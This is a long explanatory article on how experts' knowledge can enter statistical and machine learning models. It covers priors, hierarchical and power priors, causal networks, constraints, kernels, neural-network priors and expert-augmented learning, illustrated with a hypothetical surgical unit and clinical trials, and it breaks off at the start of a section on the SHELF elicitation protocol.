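# Expert knowledge in machine learning models and in the decisions made with them: priors, peer review and human oversight

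## What a prior is and where a human decides

A machine learning model is a computer program that estimates unknown quantities from data, such as the chance that a patient will suffer a complication or that a borrower will default. When data are scarce, for example because a disease is rare or a hospital unit opened only last month, experts often know things that are missing from the data. They can contribute this knowledge at two points. Before the analysis, a statistician can write it into the model as a probability distribution, called a *prior*. After the analysis, the experts can weigh the model's prediction and decide what to do about it. Bayesian statistics provides the mathematics for working with priors, while research on decision-making, peer review and human oversight examines how people use predictions.

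In a hypothetical case, a hospital opens a new surgical unit, and 4 of its first 20 patients suffer a serious complication. The observed rate is 20%, but 20 patients is a small sample, and a senior surgeon who has watched many similar units open expects a rate nearer 10%. The hospital has to decide how much weight to give the surgeon's expectation.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The surgeon's expectation is a probability only in the subjective sense, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. In the frequentist sense, a probability is the share of times an event would occur if the same situation were repeated endlessly, and the hospital opens this unit only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, epistemology, the philosophy of mind and cognitive science all model states of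 opinion as subjective probabilities, and learning as the updating of those probabilities.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter defends the subjective reading of probability in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). Outside a few settings such as dice, lottery balls and subatomic physics, he argues, there is no true probability to estimate. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can later measure the rainfall but not the 70%. Personal probabilities can still be good or bad. On the definition Spiegelhalter favours, the forecaster's are good if it rains on about 70% of the occasions given that figure. Numbers are also harder to misread than words. In 1961 US military chiefs gave a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. This became "a fair chance" in the report that reached President Kennedy, and the invasion failed.

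A 1931 theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti connects belief of this kind to ordinary statistical models. It applies to a person who judges a sequence of events to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to the probability that person gives the sequence. Such a person should act as if every event had the same fixed but unknown chance, and should express uncertainty about that chance as a probability distribution. Anyone who thinks the order of the surgical patients carries no information can therefore treat the unit as having a single underlying complication rate, and needs a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of that rate before the results come in.

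### Bayes' rule and the surgical unit

The definitions in the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, are typical of the field. The prior is the probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the study. The *likelihood* relates those quantities to the data: for each possible complication rate, it gives the probability of the results that the unit actually saw. If the true rate were 10%, exactly 4 complications in 20 patients would turn up about 9% of the time. At a true rate of 20% the figure is about 22%, and at 30% it is about 13%. The *posterior* is the distribution that results from combining prior and likelihood. Bayes' rule gives the combination:

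p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ is the unknown complication rate and y is the data. The term p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) the likelihood and p(θ | y) the posterior. The denominator p(y) is the probability of the data averaged over all rates the prior allows. It only scales the result so that the posterior adds up to one.

For a proportion, the usual prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and its height at each rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Suppose a statistician has fitted Beta(3, 25) to a few of the surgeon's judgements. Its mean is 3/28, or 10.7%, and its height is proportional to θ^2 × (1−θ)^24. The likelihood of 4 complications and 16 uneventful operations is proportional to θ^4 × (1−θ)^16. Multiplying the two adds the exponents and gives θ^6 × (1−θ)^40, which is the shape of Beta(7, 41), with a mean of 7/48, or 14.6%. The update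 therefore adds the number of complications to a and the number of uneventful operations to b. Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, as it does here. In most large models the prior is not conjugate, and the posterior has to be computed numerically.

A statistician who preferred not to use the surgeon's judgment might start from Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that gives every rate between 0 and 100% the same weight. With data from the same 20 patients, the posterior is then Beta(5, 17), which has a mean of 22.7%.

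| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior after 4 complications in 20 | Posterior after 400 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's, Beta(3, 25) | 10.7% | Beta(7, 41), mean 14.6% | Beta(403, 1625), mean 19.9% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | Beta(5, 17), mean 22.7% | Beta(401, 1601), mean 20.0% |

The two answers differ by eight percentage points after 20 patients and by less than a fifth of a point after 2,000, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. The surgeon's prior counts as much as 3 + 25 = 28 patients, so it has 58% of the total weight after 20 real patients and 1.4% after 2,000. *A practical guide to adopting Bayesian analyses in clinical research* describes the same pattern for medical trials, where differences between priors matter less as the sample grows. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, suggests translating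 a prior into equivalent data as one way to help people judge it, and adds that the source of such prior data should be examined as critically as the source of the study data. With the prior expressed this way, the surgical unit can replace a vague worry about subjectivity with the specific question of whether the surgeon's experience deserves more weight than everything the unit has recorded so far.

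The flat prior has a mean of 50%, so it pulls the estimate above the observed 20%. It also makes a complication rate of 90% as likely as one of 10%, which nobody in surgery believes. The FDA cautions that priors meant to add little information can put weight on implausible values and, when data are scarce, have a large effect on the estimates. There is also no single agreed way to express ignorance. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* lists four Beta distributions that could all serve as non-informative priors, from Beta(1, 1) down to Beta(0.001, 0.001). For the surgical unit, they give posterior means between 20.0% and 22.7%. That range is small compared with the effect of the surgeon's prior, but a person still has to choose which distribution to use.

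### Uncertainty that data can remove, and variation that stays

Spiegelhalter uses a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Before tossing it, he asks a listener for the probability of heads, and the listener says 50%. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and repeat 50%, although the outcome is now fixed and they are uncertain only because they haven't seen it. Uncertainty from chance is called *aleatoric* (or aleatory), and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*.

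The surgical unit has both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows its underlying complication rate, though data from more patients would narrow the estimate. Even if everyone agreed that the rate was 14.6%, nobody could tell whether the next patient would have a complication.

How much of a decision-maker's uncertainty is chance and how much is ignorance depends on the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes starting with the action someone has to take and the loss from each possible result, then measuring uncertainty as the loss that person expects even from the best available action. When the loss is the squared error of a guess, this measure equals the variance. Under the surgeon's posterior, ignorance of the unit's rate accounts for only about 2% of the variance in whether the next patient has a complication, and the rest is chance.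 For a hospital board that wants to know the rate itself, all of the uncertainty is ignorance, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Data from further patients would steadily reduce the board's uncertainty but would barely improve the prediction for the next patient.

The border between the two sorts can also move. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in classification models, points out that measuring additional features can reduce variation that looked irreducible. If the unit also recorded each patient's age and heart function, some of the variation that had looked like chance would become predictable.

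More data of the same kind can also fail to remove ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple construction. All the training cases come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips, while a hidden switch fixes the outcome in a second region. A single case from the second region would reveal the switch's position, but no number of cases from the first can. Real data are seldom this uninformative, and Young shows that even a small share of cases from the second region is eventually enough, though halving that share doubles the number of cases needed. A surgical unit that had operated almost entirely on patients under 60 would be in a similar position if the hospital asked about patients over 80. In this situation the prior's influence does not shrink as records accumulate, and outside knowledge stays useful longest. Mikkola, Martin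 and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review of methods for obtaining priors from experts, likewise note that analysts prefer to ask an expert about quantities that the available data cannot verify.

### From expert to outcome

The steps, in order, are expert, prior, model, prediction, human decision and outcome. In the surgical unit, the surgeon's belief becomes the prior Beta(3, 25), which the model combines with the 20 results to predict a 14.6% chance of a complication for the next patient. A medical director then decides whether to carry on, pause or investigate, and might well decide differently if the prediction were 22.7%. The outcome is how well patients recover after that decision.

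Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the later part of this chain in general terms. Training data yield a predictive model, the model's probabilities and a loss function determine an action, and the true state of the world determines the resulting loss. The action is optimal only under the model's probabilities, so it can turn out badly if they match the world poorly, even when every calculation is correct. The people who check the model and those who act on it therefore still have work to do.

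Expert opinion enters the chain at three places. One is the model's assumptions, which include much more than the prior. The likelihood for the surgical unit assumes that every patient faces the same risk and that one operation has no bearing on the next. A new team that improves with practice would break the assumption of equal risk, because its early patients would fare worse than later ones. Spiegelhalter makes the same point about a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. Its precise P value depended on treating patients as independent and equally at risk, which they were not, but the benefit to patients on ventilators was large enough for the conclusion to stand. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) extends the argument to methods without an explicit prior, because the penalty terms that many of them use to keep estimates stable act as implicit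 priors. When Vehtari, one of Mikkola's co-authors, announced their review on a statistics blog, a commenter remarked that sceptics object to the prior but accept the likelihood without question.

Expert judgment also enters when the model is reviewed. The FDA's draft guidance asks companies to fix and justify their priors in advance, and to document the assumptions behind them so that its staff can examine them. A reviewer who finds the surgeon's 28 imaginary patients too many, or the assumption of equal risk too crude, can change the prediction without supplying a number.

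The last place where expert knowledge enters is the judgement on each case. The director may know that two of the four complications followed a fault in a machine that the hospital has since replaced, which the model does not take into account. That is a good reason to depart from the prediction. But if the director also lowered the risk estimate because units like this one usually have a complication rate of about 10%, that opinion would count twice, because the surgeon's prior already includes it. People who make the final decision therefore need to know what went into the model as well as its prediction.

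### Why elicitation remains rare

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for turning an expert's judgement into probabilities. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s, but Mikkola and colleagues found that only a tiny fraction of the people who regularly build probabilistic models used its tools. They give three reasons for this, which they consider about equally important.

The technical reason is that nobody knows how to design methods that are accurate, fast and general enough for any model. Eliciting a single quantity, such as one complication rate, is well studied. Models with many unknowns are much harder, because an expert has to judge how the unknowns vary together. One common way of describing this dependence requires d(d + 1)/2 numbers for d unknowns, or 210 for a model with 20. A neural network has thousands of unknowns, and they have no meaning that an expert could recognise.

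The practical reason is that elicitation programs have mostly been separate from the software people use to build models, with their own interfaces and data formats. Testing their value properly would also require senior experts to work with unfamiliar systems, possibly for weeks or months.

The societal reason is that elicitation has few persuasive successes. Many scientists have long avoided subjective priors for the sake of objectivity, and funders see little reason to pay for better methods without a prominent example of elicitation improving an important result. Mikkola and colleagues admit that their argument is circular, since such an example would require good tools. They present all three reasons as their own assessment, based on the literature and contact with users of modelling software, because they knew of no systematic research on the question.

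The practical obstacle has shrunk somewhat since then. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) presents a Python package that takes expert statements about a model's unknowns or about observable results and searches for priors that agree with them. *bayprior* (2026) describes an R package with a point-and-click interface that fits six families of distributions, including Beta. In a user study of *PriorWeaver* (2025), participants rated the tool more helpful for expressing their knowledge than a comparison tool, and said that having it would make them more inclined to use Bayesian methods. Those ratings are evidence about the tool's convenience, not about whether the priors stated with it are right.

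Practice has changed less. In *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group on Bayesian methods in software engineering research, a participant said that most priors in the field are deliberately uninformative because it is young and has little strong evidence to put into them. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 late-stage medical trials published between 2019 and 2024 that used Bayesian methods for their main analysis. Of the 57 that described their priors clearly enough, 75% used vague or weakly informative priors throughout.

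Only one of the 69 trials, ODYSSEY, built a prior from elicited opinion. It was a trial of an HIV treatment in 85 very young children and 707 older children. Before any results were available, the investigators asked clinicians how much the treatment's effect was likely to differ between the two groups, and used the answers to set how much the older children's results should inform the estimate for the younger ones. The younger children's data alone gave a difference in treatment failure of −18%, with an interval from −36% to +2%. The elicited prior changed the estimate to −10%, with an interval from −19% to −2%. Both analyses showed the new treatment to be no worse than standard care, but only the one with the clinicians' prior showed it to be better.

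## Whether expert knowledge should enter the model, and in what form

The clinicians' prior changed the conclusion of the ODYSSEY trial, which is an improvement only if the clinicians were roughly right. How accurate an expert has to be depends on the amount and noisiness of the data and on the confidence the expert expressed. In a simple model, one inequality combines these three factors.

### When an informative prior helps

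Linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature of a case by a coefficient and adding up the results. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. For one coefficient, an expert supplies a normal prior with standard deviation τ, and its centre misses the true value by δ. The noise in the outcome has variance σ², and there are n cases. The posterior mean then gives the expert's centre a weight of w = σ²/(σ² + nτ²) and gives the rest to the estimate from the data. Its expected squared error is

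w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

The first term is the bias from the expert's mistake, and the second is the noise that remains. A flat prior adds no bias but keeps all the noise, σ²/n. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a study of priors supplied by large language models, compare the two errors. The informative prior does at least as well as the flat one when

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the condition works out as follows.

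| Error of the prior's centre, δ | The prior helps | Change in expected squared error at n = 10 | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at every sample size | −29% | −4% |
| 0.75 | up to n = 16 | −3% | +1% |
| 1 | up to n = 2 | +33% | +7% |

If δ² is below 2τ², the left side of the inequality is negative and the prior helps at any sample size. An expert can therefore miss by up to 1.4 times the stated standard deviation without doing harm. Overconfidence is more dangerous. An expert who misses by 0.5 but states a standard deviation of 0.1 helps only up to n = 4, and at n = 10 more than doubles the expected error.

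Nobody knows δ in advance, so the inequality can show what matters but cannot serve as a test. A flat prior is also a weak baseline. Many statisticians would instead use a prior centred on zero, which pulls every coefficient towards "no effect" and needs no expert. Zou and Liu note that if a model has at least five such coefficients, the data can set the width of the prior around the expert's centres, and the result beats a flat prior whatever the true values are. It is not guaranteed to beat a zero-centred prior.

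The same trade-off between bias and noise applies to the surgical unit, although it is not a regression. Combining the surgeon's Beta(3, 25) prior with the observed data gives a smaller expected squared error than using the observed rate alone whenever the true complication rate is between about 4% and 26%. The surgeon expects 10.7%, so the prior would still help if the true rate were nearly twice that. An estimate from twenty patients is so noisy that even a fairly inaccurate prior improves it.

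A study that uses no prior still relies on opinion. Ji (2026) points out in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that a conventional sample-size calculation needs guesses at the event rate in the control group and the size of the effect. Both usually come from earlier studies or clinical judgement, but the analysis then treats them as fixed numbers and ignores their uncertainty.

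### Distributions on parameters

The surgeon's Beta(3, 25) is the most direct form of expert knowledge, a distribution over one unknown quantity. This form suits quantities the expert can picture. Mikkola and colleagues observe that parameters in physics-based models, such as the weight of a star, usually have a meaning outside the model. In the social sciences, parameters often have a meaning only within the model, so an expert cannot judge them in isolation.

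It sometimes helps to translate an expert's belief onto the scale the model uses. Suppose the unit's statistician adds age to a logistic regression model, which works with the logarithm of the odds. The surgeon has no intuition for log-odds, but believes that ten more years of age multiply the odds of a complication by about 1.5, and almost certainly by between 1 and 2.25. On the logarithmic scale, this belief becomes a normal prior with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Methods for questioning experts produce numbers of this kind.

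The log-odds scale can also mislead a statistician who wants to stay neutral. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10 on the log-odds of a complication puts about 65% of its weight on risks below 1% or above 99%, even though it looks vague. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors for a related reason, the problems they cause in computing and interpreting the posterior.

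Experts can also estimate the wrong quantity. A surgeon who has seen older patients do worse has seen the combined effect of age and frailty. If the model includes frailty as a separate feature, the coefficient for age should reflect only the difference age makes among equally frail patients. Zou and Liu traced much of the error in language models' priors to this confusion.

### Hierarchical models

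An expert may be unsure of a quantity and still know which other quantities it resembles. A hierarchical model uses that knowledge. It treats the true values of several groups as draws from one common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates both from all the groups together. The estimate for a single group is then a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − B) × the group's own result + B × the overall mean, where B = s²/(s² + τ²)

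Here s is the standard error of the group's own result. Small groups have large standard errors, so the model pulls them further towards the overall mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

Suppose the hospital belongs to a chain whose other surgical units average a 10% complication rate, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The new unit's 20% rate has a standard error of about 9 points, so B is 0.83 and the estimate is 11.7%. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead, B would be 0.44 and the estimate 15.6%. The surgeon now has to judge whether the new unit belongs with the others and how much such units vary, instead of naming a rate.

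The FDA describes a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in which a hierarchical model estimated the drug's effect separately for Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world. A company has proposed a trial for a rare form of childhood epilepsy that would use data from earlier trials in other types of epilepsy.

The method goes wrong when a group really is different. If the new unit has a serious problem with its equipment, shrinkage moves its alarming 20% towards the average of units that have no such problem. The method is also harder to use with few groups. Four regions provide little information about how much regions vary, so the prior on τ, which someone still has to choose, can determine how strongly the estimates are pulled together.

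### Priors built from earlier data

Hospitals and drug companies often hold records of similar patients. The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, turns such records into a prior at reduced weight. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

The term π₀ is an initial prior, usually a vague one. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that a₀ = 0 leaves only the initial prior, while a₀ = 1 gives the same result as analysing the old data first and using the full posterior as the new prior. For values in between, N₀ old observations count as roughly a₀N₀ new ones.

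Suppose an older unit in the same hospital had 30 complications in 300 patients, and the initial prior is the flat Beta(1, 1). With a₀ = 0.1, the old records count as 3 complications in 30 patients. Adding the new unit's 4 in 20 gives Beta(8, 44), with a mean of 15.4%. At full weight, the mean falls to 10.9%, and the new unit's results hardly affect it.

For more than two decades there was no formula for the best a₀. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives one for the case where the aim is to predict the new data well. It depends on D, the average divergence between the old and new distributions, which is zero when they are identical. If the model has d unknowns, the number of old observations worth borrowing, E, satisfies

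1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D/d

If the two distributions are identical, E equals N₀ and the old data should count in full. If they differ at all, E cannot exceed d/(2D), however large the archive. For example, if the new unit's true rate is 20% and the old unit's is 10%, D is about 0.037 and the 300 old patients should count as 13 new ones. An archive of 300,000 patients would still count as fewer than 14. If the new unit's true rate were 12%, the 300 old patients would count as about 137. Reznik's general derivation assumes that the borrowed sample is small compared with the new one, so for a unit with 20 patients these figures indicate only the scale.

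The formula depends on a true rate that nobody knows, but a rough guess at D is enough. Doubling the best a₀ worsens the predictive score by only about 0.15 units for each unknown in the model. Using a large, incompatible archive at full weight is much worse than ignoring it. Reznik also shows that discounting all the old records predicts better than keeping a subset at full weight, because the discounted estimate still benefits from the precision of the whole archive.

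Other methods use the new data to set a₀, the weight given to the old data. Reznik reports a proof by Shen and colleagues that one common version drives a₀ to zero when the two sources differ at all, but does not bring it to one when they agree. Reznik argues that shrinking a₀ to zero is correct in a growing archive, since E can level off at its maximum as a₀ falls. Keeping a₀ below one when the sources agree, however, discards useful information.

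Regulators have accepted analyses that borrow data from other trials. The main analysis of the late-stage trial of REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, incorporated data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. In applications to use two diabetes drugs in children, supporting analyses borrowed data from trials in adults. The FDA's reviewers judged this reasonable because the disease works similarly in both groups, although it progresses differently. An expert setting a power prior mainly has to make this kind of judgement about relevance. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of its draft guidance, the FDA also tells companies to consider the quality of outside data, the design of the original studies and whether individual patient records are available.

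### The structure of a causal or Bayesian network

Experts sometimes know which things influence one another without being able to put numbers on the influence. A *Bayesian network* records this as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend directly on it. The diagram breaks the joint probability of all the variables into small pieces:

p(x₁, …, xₖ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₖ | parents of xₖ)

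The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it. Suppose the surgical unit records five yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is old, whether the patient is frail, whether the operation is an emergency, whether the team is experienced and whether a complication follows. Without a diagram, the joint distribution needs 31 numbers. If the surgeon draws an arrow from age to frailty, and arrows from frailty, emergency and experience to complications, the network needs only 13. Eight of these are for complications, one for each combination of its parents' values. The unit can estimate the 13 numbers from its data or ask experts for them. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish asking experts for these probabilities from eliciting a prior, because the experts' answers go straight into the model with no likelihood to update them.

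In a *causal* network, the arrows also describe what would happen if someone intervened. In a well-known study of pneumonia, a model trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated patients with asthma faster and more aggressively. A doctor could have drawn the arrows from asthma to intensive treatment and from treatment to survival. Without those arrows, a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged the patients who most needed care.

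Expert knowledge is hard to replace because records of who was treated and who survived often cannot show which way an arrow should point, but it is also hard to correct. In the surgeon's diagram, age affects complications only through frailty. If age also matters in some other way, fitting the model with the diagram fixed will not reveal the error, however much data there is. An unrecorded common cause, such as poverty, can lead to the same kind of error. Drawing every possible arrow avoids the mistake but removes the benefit of the diagram, because each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a variable's table.

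### Constraints

A doctor may be unable to say how much risk a higher dose adds, yet be confident that it never lowers the risk. The model can take in this knowledge by giving zero prior probability to every combination of risks that breaks the rule. For three doses, this means

prior(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) ∝ p₀(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) if θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₃, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that 1 of 10 patients has a serious side effect at the low dose, 3 of 10 at the middle dose and 2 of 10 at the high dose. If the model includes the doctor's constraint that risk never falls as the dose rises, the best-fitting risks are 10%, 25% and 25%, because the model treats the apparent fall as noise and merges the top two groups. If the three risks have independent flat priors, this constraint rules out five of their six possible orderings.

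The assumption that serious side effects become more common as the dose rises is widespread in early cancer trials, which raise the dose step by step towards a target rate of such effects, often 20% or 30%. Ji warns that the assumption often fails when patients receive two drugs together. Statisticians can then impose only a partial ordering, which specifies which dose is more toxic for some pairs of doses and leaves the other pairs unordered.

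Data cannot correct a strict constraint or a missing arrow, because a possibility with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, even if thousands of patients contradict the rule. An expert who is only fairly sure should state a strong preference for one direction and leave the other possible.

### Gaussian process kernels

Knowledge about a whole curve, such as how a unit's complication rate changes over time, does not reduce easily to a few parameters. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its central part is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points go together. A common choice is

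k(t, t′) = v × exp(−(t − t′)² / (2ℓ²))

The variance v sets how far the curve moves from its average, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it can change. With a length scale of six months, the correlation between two values of the curve is 0.99 if they are one month apart, 0.61 at six months and 0.01 at eighteen months. A surgeon who thinks the unit's performance drifts over about half a year has therefore almost chosen the kernel. A *periodic* kernel suits a rate that rises every winter, because it makes each January's value closely correlated with the previous January's.

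*Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2025) presents this link between kernel and behaviour as the main attraction of Gaussian processes. Once the average is set, the kernel completely determines how the functions behave, but it may fix the wrong behaviour. If the hospital replaces a faulty machine on 1 March, the complication rate may drop overnight, and a smooth kernel will spread the drop over the months on either side. Computing time is also a practical limit. In the basic method it grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long.

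### Priors for neural networks

A neural network handles large data sets more easily, but an expert has no sensible way to put a prior on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, because a single weight has no fixed meaning. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights without changing any prediction. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software package for Bayesian neural networks, calls formulating a good prior on the weights "virtually impossible". Most engineers give every weight an independent normal prior centred on zero for convenience.

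Even that default favours some functions over others. Alberts and Bilionis recall that the default prior approaches a Gaussian process as a network's layers grow wider. The kernel of that process depends on the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. An engineer who picks an activation function for speed therefore also picks a prior on functions, probably without meaning to.

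One solution is to start from the functions and work back to the weights. Alberts and Bilionis choose a kernel first, then make each set of weights as probable as the function it produces:

p(w) ∝ exp(−½⟨f_w, S⁻¹f_w⟩)

Here f_w is the network's function and S is an operator built from the kernel. The term in angle brackets is small for functions that the kernel favours. In a test on Brownian motion, an extremely jagged random path, 20 components of the kernel were enough to hold 99% of the variance, but the networks followed the broad movements and missed the fine ones. They needed about 1,000 components before a statistical test stopped finding differences at most points in time. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, pursue the same goal by training the activation functions, and report that a single wide layer can then match the desired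 prior.

In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) tested whether a prior on functions improves predictions. Their networks predicted where ships in New York harbour would be over the next ten minutes, using 10 to 20 minutes of earlier positions, or about five to ten data points per ship. With so little data, a prior could help considerably. The researchers kept the ordinary prior on the weights and added a penalty, evaluated at a limited set of points, for movement that a smooth kernel would make unlikely.

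| Prior | Average position error | Error after ten minutes | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On weights only | 3.03 km | 4.47 km | 18.90 |
| Smoothness added, points placed by clustering | 2.80 km | 3.97 km | 19.31 |
| Smoothness added, points placed near turns and slowdowns | 2.66 km | 3.82 km | 18.96 |

Placing the points where ships manoeuvre, which itself draws on seafaring knowledge, gave the most accurate position forecasts. The evidence is thin, however, because the test covered only 40 trajectories and the average error per trajectory had a standard deviation of about 1.7 km, several times the gain of 0.37 km. The log score, which also takes the stated uncertainty into account, did not improve, while another score of the whole forecast improved slightly, from 1.51 to 1.41 km.

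Experts can also state rules about a network's outputs. *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) lets experts mark regions where the output should lie and regions where it cannot. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) accept any rule if a formula can score how badly a network breaks it. They compute this score on cases without known outcomes, then build a prior that favours weights with low scores.

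In an intensive-care test, a network predicted whether patients needed treatment for low blood pressure. Adding a clinical rule that recommended treatment for certain combinations of abnormal results, such as high lactate with low bicarbonate, made almost no difference. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), was 0.6983 with the rule and 0.6981 without it. In an image test with a misleading patch in the background, a rule to ignore the background raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. For a swinging double pendulum, a rule that friction must drain energy cut the average violation from 0.032 to 0.0025, but the prediction error rose from 0.0036 to 0.0041. The researchers attribute that last result to the 18,000 labelled examples, which were already enough for the network to predict well. A rule can still be worth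 having in such cases if a physically impossible prediction would be particularly harmful.

### Expert-augmented machine learning

The methods described so far ask experts for knowledge before the model has seen the data. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked them afterwards. Their algorithm searched the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital and found 126 rules that helped predict death in hospital. Each rule picked out a group of patients, for example those within certain ranges of age, heart rate and blood oxygen. Without seeing how many patients had died, fifteen clinicians then rated each group's risk against that of all patients on a five-point scale. They took 41 minutes on average.

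The researchers ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' ratings and once by actual deaths, and compared the ranks. A general version of their method fits the model with an added penalty:

λ × Σ (|Δₖ| / sₖ) × |cₖ|

For rule k, Δₖ is the difference in rank, sₖ is the spread of the clinicians' ratings and cₖ is the rule's weight in the model. A rule loses influence when the clinicians contradict the data, and loses more if they agree with one another. Like others of its kind, this penalty acts as an implicit prior. The number λ sets the clinicians' overall influence. The main experiments used a simpler version that removed the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most.

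Some of those disagreements exposed faults in the data. The database gave patients on breathing tubes the lowest score for consciousness because staff could not test their responses. A low score therefore covered both these patients, 19% of whom died, and unresponsive patients without a tube, 28% of whom died. A measure of blood oxygen was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most of the patients with missing values had no breathing tube, so the model had partly learned to use the oxygen figure as a sign of whether a patient had one. The clinicians used it to judge how well the lungs were working.

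In other cases the clinicians were probably wrong. They overrated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fair condition, and underrated the danger of high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood. The penalty applies whether the data or the clinicians are wrong, so it also weakens true rules that the clinicians don't believe.

Whether the ratings improved predictions depended on the test. Removing the disputed rules made predictions worse on other patients from the same database, but removing the most disputed rules improved them on new patients from 2008 to 2012 and on a later release of the database, in which engineers had rebuilt many of the variables. Keeping only the 53 least disputed rules reduced accuracy again. When tested on the later release, models built from the less disputed rules needed about 400 training patients to reach their best performance, while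 models with all the rules needed about 800.

The clinicians' knowledge therefore helped when conditions changed between training and use. Developers can easily miss this benefit because they usually tune a model on a random part of the training data. Gennatas and colleagues note that, with enough data, such tuning would set λ to zero and discard the clinicians' ratings, even if the model were about to move to a hospital where the ratings would help. The study used only one hospital, so it did not test such a move.

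### Matching knowledge to a form

The best form depends on what the expert actually knows, and a single model can combine several of them.

| What the expert knows | Form | What the expert supplies | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rough size of a quantity | Distribution on a parameter | A central value and a range | The range is too narrow, or the expert has a different quantity in mind |
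| Which groups are alike | Hierarchical model | A set of comparable groups and how much they vary | The model hides a group that really is different |
| How relevant older records are | Power prior | A weight between 0 and 1 | A large, incompatible archive swamps the new data |
| What influences what | Causal or Bayesian network | A diagram of arrows | The diagram lacks an arrow or a common cause |
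| The direction of an effect | Constraint | An ordering or a forbidden region | The rule has exceptions that no data can restore |
| How quickly a curve changes, or whether it repeats | Gaussian process kernel | A length scale or a period | The real curve jumps |
| How a neural network's predictions should behave | Prior on functions or outputs | A kernel, or a rule that a formula can score | Accuracy barely changes when data are plentiful |
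| Which patterns in the data make sense | Expert-augmented machine learning | Ratings of rules found by an algorithm | True rules that the experts doubt lose influence |

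## Turning one expert's judgement into a distribution

Most of these forms need numbers from an expert, and the numbers depend on how the expert is asked. Statisticians therefore follow a written protocol and appoint a *facilitator*, who runs the elicitation but does not supply the judgements. One of the leading protocols is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. SHELF is designed for groups but needs "only trivial modification" for a single expert. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) explains the reasoning behind each step and describes a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health on long-term illness in 2035.

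### From a definition to a fitted prior

The facilitator and the surgeon first define the quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle measure it. They could replace "the unit's complication rate", which is too vague, with the share of patients who would die, return to the operating theatre or need unplanned intensive care within 30 days if the unit treated thousands of patients like its present ones without changing its staff or methods. The quantity should also be one the expert can think about. For example, the Department of Health wanted the number of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over, but O'Hagan's experts judged only the percentage change in the rate per thousand people. The other two inputs, the rate in 2012 and the projected population, came from existing data.

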